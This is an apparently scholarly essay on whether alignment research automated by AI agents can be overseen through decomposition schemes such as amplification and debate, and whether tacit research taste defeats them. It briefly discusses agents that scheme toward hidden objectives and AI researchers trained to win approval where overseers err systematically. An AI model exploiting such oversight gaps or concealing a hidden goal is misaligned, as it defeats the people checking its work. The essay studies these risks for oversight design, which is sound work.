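# Research taste, tacit judgment and the automation of alignment research by decomposition

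## The plan to check alignment research piece by piece, and the objection from taste

Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Alignment in this sense concerns a system's aims, not its skill or morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that an aligned system may be too weak to do what its user asks, and that it may faithfully run a phishing attack for a scammer. The harder part of the field deals with systems more capable than the people who have to check them.

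Few people do this work. According to an estimate in Transformer, about 100 people were researching catastrophic risks from AI full-time when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many were by 2025. AI companies use each generation of models to help build the next, so safety research that stays at human speed will probably fall behind. The plan is therefore to have AI systems do most of the alignment research too. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, described the plan as training a roughly human-level AI to do alignment research, then asking it to work out how to align superintelligence.

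In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a staged version of the plan before criticizing it. Developers build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and probe other models for faults, and they confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The agents and their human colleagues then gather evidence about the next generation of agents, and that generation helps assess the one after it. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Early on, people choose the research directions and weigh the evidence. Later, the agents do much of that work too, and people act more like a funding body reading reports on its grants.

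Part of this has already happened. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude writes almost all of the research code there. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude worked on how to train a strong model well when only a weak model is available to teach it. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could reach. After five more days the copies had recovered 97%, though their best method brought no statistically significant gain on a production model. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy, and Claude found methods that improved the scores on all ten. In both studies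 the agents could check their ideas against a benchmark. A lot of alignment research has no such benchmark, and a person has to judge whether an idea has worked.

### Whether anyone can trust the overseer

That person is the overseer, someone whose judgments, perhaps made with AI help, are used to train or check an AI system. If developers reward an AI researcher whenever the overseer approves of its work, it learns to produce work that gets approved. This is fine where the overseer is right, but where the overseer is consistently wrong, training removes the mistakes the overseer can see and leaves the others. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this would happen even if no agent intended any harm. They add that agents make mistakes no human colleague would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's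 purpose to the model being tested.

People also judge a colleague's paper partly by what they know of the colleague. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that readers usually have good evidence that a human author was trying to do good research, but may have much less evidence that an AI was. They then have to rely more on the output itself to judge the work.

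Poor judgment has persisted for long periods in other sciences. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show how iteration corrects errors. They argue that alignment research can't rely on the same process, because an overoptimistic safety assessment may be exposed by the release of a misaligned system.

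The schemes discussed here are based on the reply that overseers need to be reliable only on small, easy, local judgments, not on the large question. Someone who could not tell whether a long safety assessment is sound may still be able to tell whether one number in it matches the log file it came from. The schemes therefore replace the hard question with several subquestions whose answers together settle it (decomposition), make each subquestion answerable by someone who does not see the whole, and then combine the answers into an answer to the original question (recombination). These methods are a form of scalable oversight, the general name for attempts to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided.

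### Amplification and debate

Suppose a team reports a new training method, and we want to know whether their experiment shows that the method made the model more honest. A tree with two levels of subquestions might look like this.

- Did the model make fewer false statements after the training?
  - On the same test questions, is the number of false answers lower than before?
  - Is the drop larger than the usual variation between runs?
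- Do fewer false statements on this test mean more honesty?
  - Do the test questions appear nowhere in the training data?
  - Did the model already know the right answers to the questions it used to answer falsely?
  - Does behavior on this test tell us much about behavior outside it?

In amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, an overseer takes the top question and hands the two questions below it to assistants. Each assistant hands smaller questions to further assistants. At each branching point, someone combines the answers from below and passes the result up. The group is slower than any one member, but it can answer harder questions. In the next stage, called distillation, developers train a model to give in one step the answers that the whole group would have given. Copies of that model serve as the assistants in the next round.

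The training step matters because trees grow fast. If each question splits into two subquestions, a tree of $n$ levels ends in $2^n$ small questions. At twenty levels that is more than a million, too many for any team to answer. The hope is that repeated rounds of delegation and training will approximate the answer the full tree would give, without anyone having to run it.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in the same year, needs to examine only one path through the tree. One AI debater answers yes to the question about honesty and supports the answer with two claims: the model made fewer false statements, and fewer false statements on this test mean more honesty. An opposing debater attacks the second claim. The first debater supports it with smaller claims, and the opponent picks the one it considers weakest, for example that none of the test questions appear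 in the training data. The argument stops there, and a human judge searches the training data. If the judge can confirm the claim, the first debater wins. Otherwise, the opponent wins. A debater who makes even one false claim therefore risks losing, provided that the opponent can find the claim and the judge can then recognize that it is false.

Combining the answers can also go wrong, because true answers to the small questions may not settle the large one. A careful version of debate therefore requires the first debater to claim explicitly that the smaller claims together imply the answer, and the other debater can attack that claim like any other. In amplification, whoever combines the answers must check this.

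Both schemes assume that people can break difficult thinking into small pieces that still make sense alone. In 2018 the non-profit Ought began studying whether this is possible, under the name factored cognition. In its set-up, each question gets a separate workspace, where one person can answer it, make notes, or ask subquestions that other people answer in their own workspaces. Each person has perhaps fifteen minutes and sees nothing of the other workspaces except the questions and answers that pass between them and any documents these point to. The isolation is deliberate. Because nobody works on the problem long enough to build up an unwritten understanding of it, everything that passes from one step to the next is on record. In the strictest form, called low-bandwidth oversight, each person sees only a small piece of the problem.

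Ought pointed out that such a system can in principle run any algorithm, so the doubt is whether people working in short, separate stints could find the right one. It also chose test cases that looked likely to be hard to break into pieces. One was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, where a normal reader would have gained a feel for the subject from the earlier exercises. Another was deciding whether a politician's statement is true, where people seem to adjust an internal picture using rules of thumb they find hard to put into words.

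### Crisp, fuzzy and conceptual work

Most of the bottom questions in the tree about honesty are easy to check. The last one, about behavior outside the test, is harder, and splitting it further may only produce more questions like it. Bowkis and colleagues describe this difference using Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as saying what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

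Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when they are also hard to supervise, because human judgment on those tasks is systematically flawed. People handle other fuzzy tasks well. They label photographs of buses reliably, for example, though hardly any of them could write down the rules for recognizing a bus. Leike reports that Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress, for reasons the team does not really understand.

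Conceptual research is the extreme case. Carlsmith uses the term for work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, because neither experiment nor formal proof is available when they need a verdict. The original proposals for amplification and debate are examples, because people had to judge the ideas before they could test them. Relativity took a great deal of insight, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual work, given how long disagreements last in philosophy and in forecasting the far future.

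A program of experiments still involves conceptual work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups benchmark design with conceptual research, at least for the purpose of automating it. On that view, the benchmarks that made Anthropic's two studies possible came from the kind of work that is hardest to check.

### The argument from taste

Research taste is the ability to judge, before proof is available, which problems are promising, which results are significant and which framings are confused. People who have it often cannot fully explain their judgments, so it looks like tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably without being able to state it fully. The objection to checking research piece by piece starts from this idea and has five steps.

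1. Alignment research depends on research taste.
2. Research taste is largely tacit.
3. Nobody can break a tacit judgment into separately checkable subquestions without losing what made it good.
4. A scheme that rests on local checks covers only what people can break up.
5. So an expert's undivided judgment remains a trusted part of the scheme.

If the conclusion holds, the reply to the worry about overseers fails where it matters most, because someone still has to answer a large, hard question correctly, and nobody can check the answer by checking its parts.

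Every step has met some resistance, though not of equal strength.

Leike plays down the claim that alignment research depends on taste (1), arguing that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of researchers' time. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that automated researchers did no better when they started from human researchers' ideas.

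Fewer people dispute that taste is largely tacit (2), but Leike thinks a written rubric, refined repeatedly, could guide automated researchers well enough in some areas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) also offers weak evidence against (2). In that study, experienced researchers' verdicts on proposals agreed more often once they had discussed their differences and only the confident verdicts were kept.

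Christiano rejects the claim that breaking up a tacit judgment must spoil it (3), and most of his argument with the critics of amplification is about this step.

Claim (4), that there is a limit to what local checks can cover, is nearly true by definition. Bowkis and colleagues qualify it by arguing that a subquestion that still calls for judgment doesn't make the scheme less useful, as long as it is easier to judge correctly than the question it came from. They leave open how often this is true in alignment research.

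On conclusion (5), Leike proposes training models on examples of research taste. A model would then make the undivided judgment instead of the expert, and people would have to trust the model and the experts whose verdicts it was trained on. Carlsmith discusses a related approach, training an AI to imitate a top researcher closely enough that people could trust it where they cannot check it. He considers it very much an open question whether this would work.

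## What research taste is

Research taste includes judgments about problems, results and framings, which go wrong in different ways, but the argument from taste treats it as a single ability. A researcher may wait months or decades to find out whether a judgment was right, and sometimes nobody finds out.

### Three judgments

A problem is promising if the researchers available, with the tools they have, are likely to achieve more by working on it than by putting the same effort into something else. If they succeed, usually after months or years, they learn that the problem was solvable, but not that it was the best choice. Failure is harder to interpret, because the problem may have been fine and the attempt poor or premature. If nobody works on a problem, there is no evidence of whether it was promising.

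Einstein made at least two long bets of this kind. One was special relativity, which succeeded after at least seven years of work by his own reckoning (Norton, *Einstein for Everyone*). The other was a single theory of gravitation and electromagnetism. He hoped for one in a 1920 lecture, *Ether and the Theory of Relativity* (Einstein, 1922), and then spent much of the next 35 years looking for it without success. Physicists knew little about the nuclear forces for most of that time, so he may have chosen a good problem too early.

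A result is significant if it ought to change what other researchers believe or do. The wait here can outlast a career. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured delayed recognition in 22 million papers. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, then added up how far the real count fell below the line:

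$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max(1,c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$, $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in that year, and $t_m$ is the year with the most citations. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero, and one that is ignored for decades before its citations suddenly rise scores very high. Ke and colleagues found that scores vary continuously, with no gap between ordinary papers and neglected ones. Many of the high-scoring papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. One of the highest scorers in physics is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete. Einstein was then the most famous physicist alive, so obscurity can't explain the paper's neglect.

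Citations measure attention, though, and a mistaken paper can attract plenty of it. The method also can't distinguish an important result that nobody ever noticed from an unimportant one.

A framing is confused if the questions it leads people to ask rest on a false assumption, so that even careful answers mislead. The luminiferous aether is the standard example. Einstein's lecture describes physicists' reasons for accepting it, although Bowkis and colleagues write that they did so without supporting evidence. Light behaved like waves in an elastic body. Its polarization seemed to require a solid medium, because transverse waves do not travel through a fluid. Fizeau's experiment with light in moving water fitted an aether that stays still while bodies move through it. Given this evidence, it was sensible to ask how fast the Earth moves through the aether.

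In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the aether and found essentially none. Physicists tried to repair the theory by suggesting that the Earth drags the aether along, or that instruments shrink in the direction of travel. Einstein's *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (1905) started instead from a magnet and a coil of wire. The current in the coil depends only on how the two move relative to each other, yet the accepted theory gave one explanation when the magnet moved and a different one when the coil did. Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest, so the question of the Earth's speed through the aether no longer had an answer. By 1920 he was willing to keep the word "ether", provided nobody ascribed a state of motion to it.

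The confusion had lasted most of a century. The failed measurements alone did not end it, because physicists could repair their theories to fit them. Physicists recognized that the framing was confused when they had a better one to compare it with, and even then some, including Lorentz, kept using the aether. If nobody thinks of a better framing, this kind of confusion can last indefinitely.

### How people acquire it

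Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, defines taste broadly as the intuitions and judgment that guide a researcher's decisions when questions are open-ended and feedback is slow. The most visible of these decisions is which problem to choose. Others are which odd result to pursue, which experiment would distinguish between two explanations, and which claim matters most in a set of messy findings.

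Nanda thinks taste is mostly learned, and compares learning it to training a neural network, which starts out poor and improves with data. The amount of data depends on how fast feedback arrives. A researcher may learn within days whether an experiment was well designed, but may need months or years to learn whether a research direction was any good. Someone who gets feedback on an experiment every two days and on a direction every six months will have feedback on about 900 experiments and ten directions after five years.

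If Nanda is right, few people can have learned to spot confused framings from their own mistakes, because a career supplies so few cases. They have to learn from substitutes for real feedback, and Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, offers several. Olah, also an interpretability researcher, uses the word more narrowly, for the ability to choose good problems, and agrees that the trouble is the cost of testing an idea. The exercises trade quality of feedback for quantity:

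- List some research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones where you still disagree after reflection.
- When somebody else tries an idea you once had, compare the result with what you expected.
- Ask other researchers how they pick their problems.
- Read the history of science, and consider why some people worked on important directions that their contemporaries ignored.
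- Ask where your own taste, and that of the people around you, has been wrong in the last few years.

Researchers who learn taste from a mentor's ratings also learn the mentor's errors. Christian Szegedy, a researcher who replied to Olah, blamed most of their own research errors on listening to criticism from respected mentors. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice. The last exercise can partly correct for a mentor's errors, but it would have been hard for a physicist in 1880, when nearly everyone around them believed in the aether.

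### Skill, ideas, preference and fashion

People with research taste usually have other abilities too, so it is easy to credit taste with what those abilities achieve. Technical skill is the easiest of them to distinguish from taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which each new model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But Anthropic had set the goal and the measure in advance, so the models never had to judge whether faster code was worth having.

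Having good ideas is also different from knowing which of them are good. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments, five at a time, forecast the outcomes and rank the five. Separate AI agents then attempted every experiment. AI auditors and novelty judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that ranking worked better than taking the experiment the model had listed first.

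Taste, unlike personal preference, should respond to failure. Someone who enjoys geometry may still enjoy it after every geometric approach to a problem has failed, but if they have taste, they should lose interest in those approaches. Preference and taste do influence each other. Olah advises researchers not to force themselves to work on something dull, and would like the problems they think most important to become the ones that excite them most. Nanda cautions that researchers tend to feel conviction well before their judgments are accurate, so a beginner's excitement is weak evidence about a problem.

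Knowledge of a field's fashions is the hardest to tell apart from taste, because researchers' choices help to set the fashion. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read the literature up to the end of 2025 and write proposals, then scored the proposals by how closely they matched what people in four research areas published in 2026. On average the agents reached 18% of the human level at matching ideas. This measures how well the agents anticipate a community, and an agent could score well by anticipating its mistakes, just as belief in the aether would have helped on a similar test in 1880. An unmatched proposal might also be a good direction nobody has taken, so the researchers had experts review proposals without knowing where they came from. The experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest. This is some evidence that fashion and merit overlap, though reviewers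 may share the fashions of their field.

### One subfield, one lucky hit

A researcher who makes good research choices in one subfield and bad ones everywhere else seems to have taste only in that subfield. Nanda says that taste often carries over poorly from other fields and can bring bad habits. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of PhD admissions, found that students who switched discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to publish exceptional work. Gaps in their training could explain this as well as a lack of taste could. Still, a strong record in ordinary machine learning is probably only modest evidence of taste in alignment.

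Luck is a more serious problem, because most reputations for taste rest on a few successes. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, tried to separate the two. In their model the impact of a work is $S=Qp$, where $Q$ is a stable factor belonging to the person and $p$ is drawn afresh for each work. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the share of the variation due to luck is then

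$$R=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_p^2}$$

with both variances measured on the logarithms. In the sciences $R$ ran from 0.517 in theoretical computer science to 0.555 in astronomy, so luck accounted for slightly more than half. One hit therefore proves little. The model gives Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, a $Q$ of only 4.8, against 1,719 for Christopher Nolan, because no other Curtiz film came close.

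Luck averages out over a long record, and on these figures it would account for only about a tenth of the variation in researchers' averages over ten papers. But a stable advantage might come from technical skill, a famous laboratory or a large grant rather than taste, and *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) warns against reading $Q$ as ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that if scientists mostly copy citations from other papers' reference lists, a modified version of that random process could produce the same pattern even without any differences in talent. Forecasts recorded before the results came in would be better evidence of taste than a list of successes, but few researchers keep them.

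### When good researchers disagree

Experienced safety researchers often disagree about proposals, as Baig and colleagues found. One of them may simply be wrong. They may also have different skills, so that a problem is promising for one and not for the other. Or they may want different things from the research. Suppose a researcher values a project $a$ by

$$V(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability that the project leads to outcome $o$, and $U(o)$ is how much the researcher cares about that outcome. The probabilities are predictions, and events can show them to be badly off. The $U$ terms are values. If one person wants to understand why a training method works and another wants a safety test ready before the next model comes out, they could agree on every probability and still choose different projects. Olah's exercises touch on this too, by asking what goals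 a researcher's taste serves.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, isolated the predictive part of research taste. They asked experts which of two published ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Individual experts agreed with the majority in 75.1% of cases, which is weak evidence of a shared view because five people guessing at random would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time.

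This poor result casts some doubt on the assumption in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) that researchers routinely form useful intuitions about such outcomes. However, Wen and colleagues chose a difficult subset, the experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and 45 pairs is a small sample. The outcomes were at least partly predictable, since a model trained on past results got 64.4% of the same pairs right. Good researchers are probably worse at quick predictions of this kind than their reputations suggest.

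The three judgments involve different mixes of prediction and value. Whether a framing is confused hardly depends on what anyone wants. For example, the Earth either has a speed through the aether or it doesn't. Whether a problem is promising or a result is significant depends more on the goals it is meant to serve. A team working on alignment can settle much of that by agreeing on its goals and writing them down. It can't settle by agreement whether its predictions are right, and an overseer would need to check those predictions.

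### How much of alignment research turns on taste

Leike says that decisions that depend on research taste take up little of a researcher's time. This fits with Anthropic, which roughly estimates that setting direction is less than a tenth of the work. Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

Hours are a misleading measure here, since one bad choice can waste all the hours that follow it. If a project depends on ten judgment calls, someone who gets each call right 90% of the time will get all ten right about 35% of the time, and someone who gets each right 70% of the time will do so about 3% of the time. Real projects are more forgiving, because people can correct a bad call if they notice it.

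Some of these judgments are made during work that looks like execution. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent tries to provoke another model into misbehaving. Someone has to decide which behaviors to look for, how realistic to make the situation, and whether an ambiguous response counts. Similar decisions appear in Anthropic's records of its own researchers working with Claude. The company picked 129 points where a researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor, but it shows that taste matters during a project as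 well as at the start.

There is some indirect support for the premise. MATS Research, which runs a training program for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Kanke cites an assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas. But senior people offer more than taste, and companies may have other reasons for having people set their agendas.

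Alignment probably depends on taste more than most AI research does. A researcher trying to make a model more capable can soon tell from a benchmark if an idea was bad. Alignment researchers can't safely test a dangerous model by releasing it, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and someone has to judge how much the substitutes reveal. Baig and colleagues therefore distinguish taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research. Premise (1) is weak for the easy kind, where quick experiments can stand in for taste, but it holds for the hard kind, where trying more ideas only produces more results that somebody has to judge.

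## Tacit knowledge: what has not been said and what cannot be

Premise (2) of the argument from taste, that research taste is largely tacit, could mean any of three things:

- Researchers have not put their taste into words, though they could.
- Nobody could put it into words.
- Researchers can put it into words, but the words are no use to people without the training.

Premise (3) adds that nobody can check a tacit judgment piece by piece without spoiling it. That would be surprising if the judgment were merely unwritten, since researchers could write down their reasons for others to check. The classic texts on tacit knowledge mostly support the claim about training, and give less support to the claim that nobody could ever put such a judgment into words.

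### Clues that people rely on

People can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance, and can recognize a face without being able to say how it differs from similar ones. In *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up such cases by writing that "we can know more than we can tell".

He explains this in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) by distinguishing focal awareness, which we have of what we attend to, from subsidiary awareness, which we have of what we rely on to attend to it. A batter attends to the ball while relying on the bat, and will miss if they look at the bat instead. If someone repeats the word "table" twenty times while concentrating on their lips and tongue, its meaning fades.

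A reviewer might form an impression of a research proposal in the same way, relying on many small details without attending to any of them. Asking different people about each detail could then lose what the details meant together. This is probably the best argument for premise (3), but Polanyi didn't think analysis always does lasting damage. He wrote that studying the separate movements of a skill can help in training, and that analyzing a face feature by feature can deepen our understanding of it if we then put the features back together. Under low-bandwidth oversight, nobody sees enough of the proposal to put its details back together.

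People who see only part of something may also miss the clue they need. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated. He recognized the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

Polanyi's "cannot tell" is weaker than it sounds, though. In one experiment he cites, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came just before an electric shock. They learned to expect the shocks but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones gave the warning. Knowledge like this is easy to state once somebody has identified the signs. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch that was too slight for them to feel or describe, but that the researchers could measure.

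Polanyi uses teaching to explain what he means by "cannot". Instructions always leave a gap that the pupil must bridge by discovering something the teacher could not tell them. Lists of symptoms, for example, are useless to medical students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside. His explanation is closest to the claim that the words are no use without training.

Polanyi applied this to the choice of research problems. He wrote that to consider a problem good is to believe that something hidden is there to find, that we can find it, and that it would be worth the effort. He thought that scientists feel themselves getting closer to a solution, and that no inquiry could succeed without this feeling. If Einstein had this feeling during his decades of unsuccessful work on a unified theory, it can't be a very reliable guide.

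### Rules and the skill of applying them

Writing down the unwritten part of research taste may not be enough to teach it. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule and maxim they can think of. The poor player memorizes them all and still plays badly, because they can't see which maxim fits the position on the board.

A further maxim about when to use the others may not fix this, because the poor player may apply that one badly too and so need another. If applying a rule well always meant first consulting a second rule, nobody could begin. So at some point people have to be able to apply a rule without being told how.

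Ryle makes the same point about logic, borrowing a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Careful versions of debate have a similar weak point. The debaters can argue over whether the smaller claims imply the answer, but the judge must still be able to see whether they do.

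But this argument can't establish premise (3), because it applies to every judgment, including the easy ones. Checking a number against a log file also takes skill that nobody has fully written down. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) gives the example of solving an equation, which requires knowing that "x" usually means the same thing in chalk as in print. Leaving this unsaid causes no trouble, because nearly everyone who does algebra knows it. An overseer can therefore rely on unwritten skills if the people answering the subquestions have them.

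Ryle held that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that people can extract principles from good practice, as Izaak Walton did for fishing and Aristotle for reasoning. But he thought such principles help only the half-trained, because experts don't need them and complete beginners can't apply them. If he was right, Leike's idea of a written rubric for research taste might work well for someone who already knows a good deal about alignment research, but badly for an outsider.

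Philosophers still argue about whether knowing how to do something is a separate kind of knowledge from knowing facts. Snowdon questions the distinction in a later paper, also called *Knowing How and Knowing That*. The argument from taste does not depend on the answer, because the poor chess player needs more than a list of maxims either way.

### Shared criteria, different verdicts

Scientists have explicit standards for judging theories. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn picks out five: a theory should be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in suggesting new findings. He thought scientists share these standards and can still reasonably disagree, because the standards are imprecise and often conflict with one another.

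The choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy and Copernicus's Sun-centered astronomy shows both problems. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the time, which used a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and why clouds move slowly. Which system was simpler depended on what people counted. Predicting a planet's position took about as much work in either, but Copernicus could explain the general pattern of its motion with one circle where Ptolemy needed two. An astronomer could apply all of these standards conscientiously and prefer either system.

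Even precise answers on each standard might not settle the matter. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories in the order A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three standards rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so a majority vote has no winner. More generally, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining separate rankings into an overall one can meet a certain set of plausible conditions. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains that Okasha used the theorem to argue that Kuhn's standards cannot determine a choice at all. The theorem assumes that each standard supplies only a ranking. Reviewers could add up scores instead if they knew how much simplicity makes up for a given loss of accuracy, but the standards don't specify this.

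Kuhn called the standards values. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects that this word makes them sound freely chosen, as if two scientists who disagreed could both be right. The objection also applies to the predictive part of research taste.

If the standards do not dictate an answer, scientists need some other way of learning to apply them. As *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* discusses, Kuhn thought they learn through training, especially on exemplars, the solved problems that every student in a field works through. A physics student may know that force equals mass times acceleration and have no idea how to apply it to a pendulum. After working through enough solved problems, the student begins to see the pendulum as similar to a problem they have already handled. Kuhn concluded that where no criteria can dictate each person's choice, we do well to trust the collective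 judgment of people trained in this way. This still relies on expert judgment, as step (5) of the argument from taste predicts, but the judgment is a community's instead of one person's.

### A laser that nobody built from the papers

In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed researchers there and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. The successful groups had all learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. People twice tried and failed to learn from someone who knew all the details but had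 never built one.

Collins's details suggest that the missing knowledge went unwritten for simpler reasons than being impossible to write down. Some researchers answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The laboratories with working lasers also did not know which details mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which a British group found impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used pieces of aluminum banister rail, and both succeeded completely.

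Collins later came to think that he had been running different kinds of tacit knowledge together. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he distinguishes three:

- **Relational tacit knowledge** is knowledge that people could state but haven't, because they are keeping a secret or don't realize what the other person needs to know. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind.
- **Somatic tacit knowledge** belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can in principle spell it out, even if riders can't use the result.
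- **Collective tacit knowledge** comes from taking part in the life of a group. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins thinks it can't judge how much variation in the finished bread is acceptable. He sees no way of making this kind explicit, as far as anyone can foresee.

Collective tacit knowledge is the most disputed kind. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* argues that people can acquire their abilities socially without there being any collective knowledge. On either account, a newcomer has to spend time with people who already have the ability.

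Tacit knowledge can also become explicit as a field matures. For about twenty years, a Moscow group reported that its sapphire crystals vibrated far longer than anyone in the West could achieve. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a Glasgow group matched the result closely enough in 1999, with a Russian visitor working alongside them. Some of what they learned was easy to write down afterward, such as hanging the crystal from a very short thread. Other parts were harder, such as how much grease the thread needed. The experimenters judged this by eye, and the visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose.

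### Which parts of research taste are tacit

Sorting research taste into Collins's kinds involves some guesswork. Very little of it can be somatic, since most alignment research happens at a computer. Much of the skill of spotting promising problems is probably relational. A researcher may know which unpublished approaches failed, or which tools give unreliable results, and could say so if asked. This would help explain why the researchers studied by Baig and colleagues agreed more often after discussing their differences, though people in a discussion may also just give way to each other.

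Judging whether a result is significant seems to draw more on collective tacit knowledge. It depends on what a field already believes and how much evidence it expects, and researchers may learn these standards much as the baker learned what counts as a good loaf. A newcomer can read every paper on honesty tests and still not know how large an improvement would impress the people who work on them.

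Confused framings are harder to classify, because it isn't clear that anyone has the relevant knowledge beforehand. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises this problem with one of Collins's own examples. Scientists who copied existing TEA lasers gave them a short electrical lead at the top, but nobody knew that its length mattered, and the paper questions whether this was knowledge at all, tacit or otherwise. A researcher who picks up good habits from a mentor may be in the same position. In 1880 physicists did not have tacit knowledge that the aether was a confused idea. Einstein may have needed tacit skill to find the confusion, but his argument against it was explicit, and other physicists could follow his example of a magnet and a coil.

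### Checking a judgment without explaining it

People can sometimes check a judgment without knowing how someone reached it. Dörfler and Ackermann (2012), in *Understanding intuition*, call intuitive knowledge tacit because people cannot explain how they arrived at it. Their claim leaves open whether anyone can test the result. For example, mathematicians could look for proofs of Ramanujan's formulas without knowing how he had thought of them.

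One of Polanyi's own examples supports this objection. In the Ames room, a distorted room built to look normal, a small boy in one corner seems taller than a man in the other. According to Polanyi, we see the boy as taller because we rely on memories of thousands of ordinary rooms, most of which we could never identify. But anyone can find out who is taller by measuring them.

Cycling is similar. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes from Collins:

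$$r\propto\frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

A rider moving at speed $v$ who tips by an angle $\alpha$ has to steer toward that side, in a curve whose radius $r$ is given by a formula in $v$ and $\alpha$. No human rides by working this out, though a robot might. The paper objects that what a robot can do has no bearing on how humans know how to ride. This seems right, but an overseer could use the formula to check whether the rider had turned sharply enough, without knowing what was going on in the rider's head.

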